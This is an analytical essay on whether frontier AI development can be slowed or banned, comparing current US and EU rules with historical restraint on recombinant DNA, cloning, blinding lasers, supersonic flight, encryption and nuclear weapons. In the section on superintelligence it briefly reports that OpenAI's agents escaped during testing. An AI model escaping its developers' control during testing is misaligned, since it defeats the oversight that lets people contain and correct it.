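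Ordinary people can handle such questions. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with Harvard's 1976 plan for a laboratory to splice genes from different species. The city appointed a board whose members included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they allowed the research with safeguards much like those scientists had recommended, and the city later became a centre of biotechnology. However, Cambridge could make rules for laboratories on its own territory, which a global assembly would not have.

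It would also have trouble gaining acceptance in Washington. If organisers drew 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American. OpenAI says in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, but it means democratic governments, which an American company can endorse much more easily.

Speed is another difficulty, since the Cambridge board took months and companies now release new models every few weeks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly meet in advance and set limits within which officials can act quickly in an emergency. That seems a better job for citizens than judging each model. An assembly could decide how much risk of disaster is tolerable, which is not a technical question, and leave evaluators to check whether a company has exceeded that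 level.

### Whether competition wears the rules down

Plenty in this record supports the realists. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of his order on 21 May, but pulled back because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The draft called for access up to 90 days before release. Companies objected that this would slow their products, and the final order called for 30, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* recounts. By the end of September, Trump was praising a voluntary accord with six companies as "self-policing".

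Europe has also pulled back on AI regulation. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The EU AI Office may also have too few staff for enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

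Competition clearly weakens rules, but not all of them equally. The EU postponed some duties but kept those for the most advanced models, and the amendments added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. No company loses a technological race by obeying that ban. The rules that have lasted seem to be those that barely reduce what models can do, or that governments want for their own security. A rule that made models much less capable would face far stronger opposition, and Amodei himself says that companies in democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China.

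This leaves room for many useful measures, including security against theft, outside testing, early access for defenders and accident reporting, but not much room for keeping AI assistive if companies can make far more money by replacing people. Leicht is probably right that assistive AI will have to become competitive, with help from taxes and subsidies, because a government is unlikely to keep a large advantage off the market for long.

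### Whether steering helps if superintelligence is lethal

Prohibitionists, by contrast, argue that if superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone, it does not matter who owns it or whether its developer has filed the right reports. The European, Californian and American rules do not forbid a company from training one. The incidents of 2026 support the prohibitionists on one point, that a sufficiently dangerous system might do all its harm before its developer had anything to release. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, when the Commission says it would not normally apply the Act.

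Supporters of governance can answer that the form of AI affects how lethal it is. A system that works in one field, or whose reasoning its developers can inspect, may never become the kind of superintelligence that prohibitionists fear. Rules that favour such systems would reduce the danger. But this works only if the rules also keep companies from building the other kind, which makes the policy partly a ban.

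Supporters of regulation can also argue that a ban would need much of what they are building. A government cannot forbid large training runs unless it knows who is carrying them out, and the EU's notification requirement provides some of that information. The government would also need inspectors who understand the models and the legal power to shut systems down. The technical means to shut them down are lacking too. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases where agents were involved and a stop might have helped, what was missing was mostly technical, so a court order would not have been enough.

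Prohibitionists therefore have good reason to support most of these rules, as long as governments do not treat them as a substitute for deciding where to stop. The rules will still seem far too slow to anyone who thinks the first superintelligence would be fatal and might arrive within two years. People have much more reason to care about the content of the rules if they expect superintelligence later or think it might be survivable.

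## How often have societies held back a useful technology?

Barnett and colleagues say that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but they discuss only a handful of technologies. A fairer test would start from a long list of things that people could have built and didn't. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked on AI strategy with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, began compiling one. He says it reached about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation. He sorted them by whether an actor held back alone, agreed with others to hold back, or had the restraint imposed from outside. He also gave what he described as subjective ratings of how strong each restraint was and how well the case would transfer to advanced AI.

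*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) divides cases of held-back technology into delays and deliberate abandonments. The delays include the flying shuttle, which weavers got in 1733 after five thousand years without it, and mechanised sawmills, which the English neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandonments include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, with 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

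Many of the delays were not deliberate restraint. Nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, for example, so nobody could have decided to forgo it. These delays are evidence against the idea that inventions arrive as soon as they are possible, but we can learn little from them about whether a government could stop a technology that companies are already selling.

Actors who held back a technology alone often did so when the project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the whole technology, or when the public disliked it. Maas thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI, which also lacked many of the features that had helped states agree to ban weapons. Since 2022, AI developers have had far more to sell along the way, and they now earn billions from each generation of models while they build the next.

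### Resisting a temptation

The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This excludes inventions that nobody noticed and projects that engineers dropped because they didn't work. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

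Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates its potential benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments, and for decades they discouraged research papers on the subject. After a prominent scientist broke that taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

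In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought the covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because an ethics board gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but not if other people die while waiting for a vaccine.

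These sums are larger than most companies will ever earn, so norms can evidently hold back something very valuable. But it is unclear who could have collected the money, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and Pfizer would not have sold many more doses by finishing two months earlier. An AI company can charge for each improvement, so the people making the decision are much more tempted.

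### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how the instructor, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop and how he complained to Berg. Mertz abandoned the experiment. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, put animal DNA into bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, which made both the danger and the commercial promise more obvious.

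In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, mainly those that might give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many biologists were dismayed, but all of them complied. The following February an international conference at Asilomar, California, decided the work could resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health and its counterparts abroad then drew up. The feared diseases never appeared, and after twenty years most such experiments were unregulated.

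Moral argument clearly started this pause, since the scientists had strong professional reasons to carry on. Self-interest helped sustain it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want to leave the rules to others. They avoided restrictive national legislation in exchange for a delay of about seven months to some of their experiments.

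Oh Se-jung's explanation for the biologists' success, that genetic engineering had little commercial value at the time, is only partly right, because Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively regulated the technology once this race began. Scientists kept to a voluntary norm for months when only some experiments were at stake, but a few broke it when a valuable product was within reach.

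Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later controversies, where people had money or deeply held values at stake. The scientists at Asilomar reached agreement before an entrenched opposition could form, and AI companies are already well past that stage.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments quickly moved to ban human cloning, and 19 members of the Council of Europe signed a protocol against it, according to RTP's *A ovelha Dolly*. Richard Seed, an American, and Severino Antinori, an Italian gynaecologist, announced that they would clone people anyway, but neither did. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody is known to have cloned a human baby.

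The law can't be the whole explanation, because many countries never banned human cloning. Greely (2020) makes this point in *A real mystery* and adds that scientists had known for almost seven years that they could clone human embryos. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the bans have held simply because very few people want the technology. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, explains that cloning animals is still inefficient and expensive. A parent would also have to accept a high risk of miscarriage or a sick child.

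Disgust at cloning probably reduced demand for it, so it is hard to separate moral feeling from lack of interest. A rough comparison is the editing of human embryos, which scientists had also condemned. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV, and he went to prison for it. A strong taboo did not stop one ambitious scientist who thought he had something useful to offer, which suggests that the ban on cloning has held more because of weak demand than because of the taboo.

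### Blinding lasers

By the mid-1990s a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was developing one to mount on a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch argued that blinding people for life was needlessly cruel. On 13 October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently, and it came into force in 1998. The Red Cross, which Sandberg quotes, said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle and "before a stream of victims gave visible proof of its tragic effects."

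Moral argument seems to have mattered more in the ban on blinding lasers than in any of the other cases. Companies had a product, armies had shown interest, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month. But the generals gave up little, because their soldiers could still shoot the enemy and armies kept the lasers they most wanted, which measure distances and guide bombs. Armies have also developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, and Sandberg notes that these may partly get around the ban. Governments also had a selfish reason to sign, since the ban protected their own troops' eyes.

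### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s many people in aviation assumed that passengers would soon fly faster than sound. Britain and France built Concorde, the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, and the US government paid Boeing to design a bigger aircraft. Opponents objected mainly to the sonic boom. In 1964 American officials had jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

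The moral argument against disturbing millions of people so that a few could save some hours helped persuade Congress, but cost did more to end supersonic passenger flight. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and after the oil price rose in 1973, only the British and French national airlines bought it. It carried passengers from 1976 until 2003 and has had no successor. The ban made the economics worse by closing the routes across America, and with so few aircraft in service, manufacturers had little chance to learn how to build cheaper ones. AI Impacts also found, in the cases it studied, that limits on using a technology slowed its development.

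The restraint on supersonic flight may not last much longer. Companies have been working on quieter designs, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the US ban on supersonic flights over land.

### Three attempts that failed

European rulers rarely tried to abolish printing. King Francis I of France tried to ban it in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks. Most rulers instead licensed printers and censored what they printed. England confined nearly all its presses to London and let the printers' guild search for illegal ones, which kept the trade small until the licensing law lapsed in 1695. But readers could still get forbidden books from Geneva or Amsterdam, where the authorities tolerated them. Sandberg finds scant evidence that the Ottoman Empire comprehensively banned printing until 1727, though people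 who think restraint can work often cite this example. Sandberg suspects that Europeans told the story to explain why they thought the empire backward.

Britain tried to keep its lead in textiles by banning the export of cotton and linen machinery in 1774, and later extended the ban to other equipment. It had already forbidden skilled workers to take their trade abroad. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to New York, having memorized the design of the machines. By the end of the following year he had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

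In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and let companies export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a Berkeley student using a network of ordinary workstations found one in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to search, so foreign customers had good reason to want the stronger product. They could get strong encryption despite the controls, because the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a program called PGP in 1991 and it soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally post overseas. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

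The British and American governments were trying to keep a technology from others while using it themselves. Their failures show how hard it is to stop knowledge from spreading, but not whether everybody could have agreed to do without the technology. This evidence is more relevant to stopping rivals from copying American models than to a ban that also binds the United States.

### How frontier AI compares

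The entries in this table are rough judgements, and each describes the situation while the restraint was in force.

| Case | Advantage to whoever goes ahead | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of cheating | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, then large profits | Other experiments | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly low | About 7 months, then rules |
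| Human cloning | Small | Other ways to have children | Many fertility and cloning laboratories | Low at first, high if anyone announced a birth | 29 years so far |
| Blinding lasers | Modest, military | Guns and dazzling lasers | Several arms makers | High once used | 31 years so far |
| Supersonic airliners | Small or negative | Ordinary jets | A few governments and manufacturers | Very high | 23 years without a service |
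| Printing | Large, economic and political | Hand copying, which was far slower | Hundreds of printers | Low for smuggled books | English licensing lasted until 1695, but books got through |
| Textile machinery | Large, economic | Hand spinning, which was far slower | Anyone with a trained mechanic | Low | Law lasted 69 years, but leaked within 15 |
| Encryption | Large, economic and military | Weak encryption | Any competent programmer | Very low | Under ten years after PGP |
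| Frontier AI | Very large, economic and military | Existing models, if rivals also stop | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for big training runs, low for copied models and new methods | Weeks or months, for single models |

Frontier AI offers the kind of advantage that the technologies societies failed to hold back also offered, but fewer people can build it and a large training run is hard to hide. Sandberg concludes from his own survey that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many different authorities. Frontier training currently meets his equipment condition but not the other two.

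In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, also sees the narrow supply chain for computing power as a significant source of leverage. He is more hopeful about restraint within one country than between countries. None of the lasting restraints in the table had to overcome both a large advantage and the lack of a common authority.

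A trained model is a file, and someone who steals it can copy it as easily as people copied PGP. A government therefore has a much better chance of preventing a model from being built than of recalling it. Dependence on AI will make recall harder still. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people may come to rely on AI at work and in their personal lives and then oppose limits on it, though job losses or misuse could lead them to support limits instead. Concorde had too few passengers to defend it, but almost any limit on AI that affected existing products would annoy a large part of the electorate. Scher and colleagues propose leaving existing systems in use, which would reduce that opposition.

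Secrecy is a particular problem when a technology offers a military advantage. Without inspections, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons did little to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then ran a huge secret programme to develop such weapons.

### What the cases can't show

Restraint has been more common than it looks. Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and failures of arms control but forget abandoned projects. Some decisions to hold back may never have left a public record. Historians may also assume that engineers dropped a project because it would not have worked, when the real reason was worry about the risk or about breaking a treaty.

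But a list of unbuilt technologies will also include many that failed for other reasons. Maas's essay counts nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous but also very expensive, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet that officials cancelled. It also counts the decision by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to end a programme for building "machines that think" in the early 1990s and spend the money on more practical computing. Nobody involved gave up a powerful AI that they could have had. The essay attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 to drivers' taste for touring and their view of petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which seems enough to explain it. Counting such cases as restraint makes people seem much more willing to give up useful technologies than they are.

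A case of restraint should count only if somebody would probably have built the technology otherwise. Blinding lasers meet that standard, and so do some of the experiments that biologists postponed in 1974. Supersonic airliners mostly don't, and human cloning is a doubtful case.

Even a perfect list of refusals would not give a base rate, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been in total. Suppose close study showed that 40 of Maas's 160 candidates were real refusals. That would be 4% of the total if societies had faced 1,000 tempting technologies, but only 0.4% if they had faced 10,000. Both totals are hypothetical, and we can't tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth.

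Restraint failed in all three cases in the table where the technology, like AI, offered a large advantage and had no good substitute. But three is a tiny sample. Even if restraint succeeded 63% of the time, it would fail in all three cases about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These cases are also well known partly because restraint failed, so they can't support even that loose estimate.

The cases disprove the broad claim that people always build what is useful and possible, since armies could have had blinding lasers for thirty years, but not the narrower claim that nobody holds back for long when the advantage is large and there is no substitute. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would therefore have no clear precedent among them. Delay has much better precedents, and Amodei is asking for only a year or two. Nuclear weapons are a better test than any of these technologies,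 because they offered an enormous military advantage and historians can roughly count the countries that considered them. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and says that they abandoned most of them.

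## What nuclear technology shows

Realists and supporters of restraint both cite nuclear weapons. Realists point out that the United States built the bomb although some of its makers dreaded the results, and that the Soviet Union had one four years later. Supporters of restraint answer that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. Both are right about the facts. Nobody prevented the bomb's development, but governments did much better at limiting its spread, and the reasons they have not used it since 1945 differ from the reasons it has not spread further.

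### The scientists' appeals

The first attempt at restraint came before anyone had begun to build a nuclear bomb. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear fission, in case Nazi Germany learned from it. A group in Paris published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites Katja Grace's finding that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. In the summer of 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a nuclear bomb.

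This was an early version of the participation argument. It was reasonable in 1939, but it depended on a guess about a rival. The German programme never got far, and by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence officers had good evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else carried on. Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret. A company that builds dangerous AI because of a rival could learn from this history by stating in advance what evidence about the rival would make it stop.

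In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for more than a few years, and that an arms race was certain without international control (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. But the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman, had decided ten days earlier to recommend using it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and kept its recommendation. Four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, had told it that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

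Szilard then collected 70 signatures, including his own, for a petition dated 17 July. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

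The Chicago scientists had little influence in large part because secrecy kept them from appealing to voters or newspapers. They also disagreed among themselves. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of them in July, the most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. The government also no longer needed them much, since they had finished most of their work.

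These appeals are weaker evidence for the realists than people often assume. Neither the report nor the petition asked the government to stop building the bomb. Employees of AI companies can also speak publicly and leave while their employers still need them. The appeals show more clearly that being right was not enough to prevent an arms race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, well within the ten years that Franck's committee had allowed, and the race it had predicted followed.

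### The Baruch Plan

The scientists had more influence after Hiroshima. Within a year, international control of atomic energy had become official American policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this happened and why the policy failed.

In March 1946 a committee advised by Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The committee thought inspecting national plants would not be enough. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would have a head start if the agreement collapsed. The United States would carry out its handover in stages and give up its bombs last.

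Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote the plan. He opened the talks on 14 June by telling delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version removed the great powers' veto over atomic matters, called for swift punishment of violators, and began with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first destroy all atomic bombs, within three months. Each country would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

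One obstacle was the order of the plan's steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would have had to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Another obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

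Neither government wanted an agreement much. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably continue until 1956. Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. But two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

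Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that cleverer diplomacy would have helped. Only very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's early death or a rough balance of power between the two countries.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is good evidence for the realists. The danger was obvious and public support for control was considerable, yet the two leading powers could not agree. But Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this is one case, and some of the causes were specific to 1946. The problem most likely to recur is the leading country's overconfidence, because a government that expects to stay ahead for ten years sees little reason to bargain. Beijing's complaint that a slower pace would preserve American dominance resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan, so Beijing would probably reject an American proposal that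 leaves the American lead untouched.

Some Americans wanted to enforce control by attacking the Soviet Union while it had no bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. Truman's government held back partly because the public was tired of fighting, and partly because Soviet troops would probably have overrun Europe in response.

### How far the bomb spread

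In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is usually credited with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets out a bargain between the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 and everyone else. The five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise not to acquire them, and in return keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

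Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, check the second promise, not to acquire weapons. They compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium actually present, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. For a long time they inspected mainly sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, and many countries have since agreed to let them inspect more widely.

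In North Korea, inspections found signs of cheating but didn't prevent a bomb. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors took samples which indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are at risk. No other country was willing to go to war to stop North Korea, and after years of bargaining it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the following month and tested a bomb in 2006.

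Inspections also explain only some of the successes. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, lists other reasons why nuclear weapons programmes ended. The United States threatened to withdraw military support from South Korea and Taiwan, and offered them protection if they complied. The expense deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, which, the article concludes, could do almost nothing about a determined country that could withstand outside pressure.

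Most countries that considered building a nuclear bomb do not have one. Ten countries have built one, counting South Africa. Maas estimates that there were 31 to 38 programmes, so between 68% and 74% ended without a bomb. This is hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that countries built the bomb because it had no substitute.

They could answer that many of these countries did have a substitute, because an American or Soviet promise of protection gave them some of the safety of a bomb, and that others had barely started work on one. This is a good answer, but it implies that a powerful government can supply a substitute on purpose. The number also doesn't show that the treaty alone kept the total down to nine, because Kennedy was giving a warning, not a careful estimate of what would happen without a treaty.

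The restraint also came late and favoured those already ahead. According to a RAND study that Hatz summarises, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It is a much stronger precedent for the United States and China keeping dangerous AI from everyone else than for giving it up themselves.

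### Why nobody has used the bomb again

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo helps to explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear that the other side will strike back. But the United States did not use its nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, where its enemies had none, even though it lost in Vietnam. Tannenwald found that American leaders increasingly thought of the bomb as something a civilised country does not use. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, resented this view and wanted to break it down, but he had to take account of it because allies and voters shared it.

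Deterrence can explain more of this restraint than it first seems to. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful friends, and the Soviet Union could have retaliated on their behalf. There were also practical reasons not to use the bomb. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would do little against scattered troops in the Vietnamese jungle, and that using them might encourage others to use them against American bases. These explanations are compatible with the taboo. Deterrence is the simpler explanation for why Washington and Moscow never attacked each other, but the taboo adds most to the explanation where retaliation was unlikely, as in Iraq in 1991.

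Survey experiments suggest that the nuclear taboo is weak among the American public. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory making a nuclear weapon. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred to drop a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

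These results count against the idea that most people regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about presidents, who would have to live with the consequences and face allies afterwards, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders. But if leaders hold back partly because they expect the public to be horrified, a public that would not be horrified is a weak safeguard.

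Luck has also played a part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. A long peace is weak evidence of how safe the world has been. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would have been a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44).

### The test-ban movement and the 1963 treaty

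In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ordinary people began to worry about fallout. Researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that settles in bones. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed.

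The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because they were harder to tell from earthquakes. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes how close the two sides seemed to come to a complete ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. Inspectors who could settle those doubts could also spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

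The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for the treaty. Others stress fear after the Cuban missile crisis and the superpowers' wish to make it harder for countries such as China to develop a bomb. Probably all of these mattered. Governments probably would not have made testing a priority without the protests, but the protesters did not decide what the treaty covered. It removed most of the fallout that had frightened people but did little to limit the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

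The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both governments put several on each and their arsenals kept growing. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* defends SALT as a step toward stronger treaties. This seems fair, since the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, though most of that decline required the end of the Cold War.

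### The freeze movement

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had often opposed one weapon at a time with technical arguments, but Forsberg's demand was easy to understand and applied to both countries. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* recounts that 59% of voters approved the freeze when campaigners put it on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, all of which Ronald Reagan carried. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. About a third of the American electorate was eventually able to vote on the freeze, and it passed almost everywhere.

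Campaigners who want to freeze AI development have modeled their effort on the nuclear freeze movement. Rothman (2026) mocks this choice in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity." Critics in the 1980s argued that a freeze would let the Soviet Union keep the new missiles it had aimed at Western Europe, while stopping NATO from deploying its own. They said Moscow would then have little reason to negotiate.

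The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983, but the freeze never became policy, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. Historians such as Wittner and Henry Maar nevertheless credit the movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles.

This treaty partly supports both sides. Reagan had proposed abolishing these missiles in 1981, and the Soviets agreed after NATO had deployed its own, much as the critics would have advised. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place. But Reagan also had to persuade a frightened public that he wanted peace, and he probably would not have put so much effort into negotiating otherwise. Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 probably mattered more than either the deployment or the public pressure.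 A movement for an AI freeze could therefore fail to get a freeze and still make some agreement more likely, if leaders in both countries had their own reasons to want one.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a separate case because governments wanted it and companies expected to make money from it. In the early 1970s, American officials expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100 that year.

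Protesters opposed many plants, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. But American utilities had begun cancelling orders years before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing was expensive. Regulation and cost are hard to separate, because when regulators demanded changes to a half-built plant, the work took longer and the owner paid more interest. Opponents could cause further delay by suing. France, where a state-owned utility built many reactors to a few standard designs, now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

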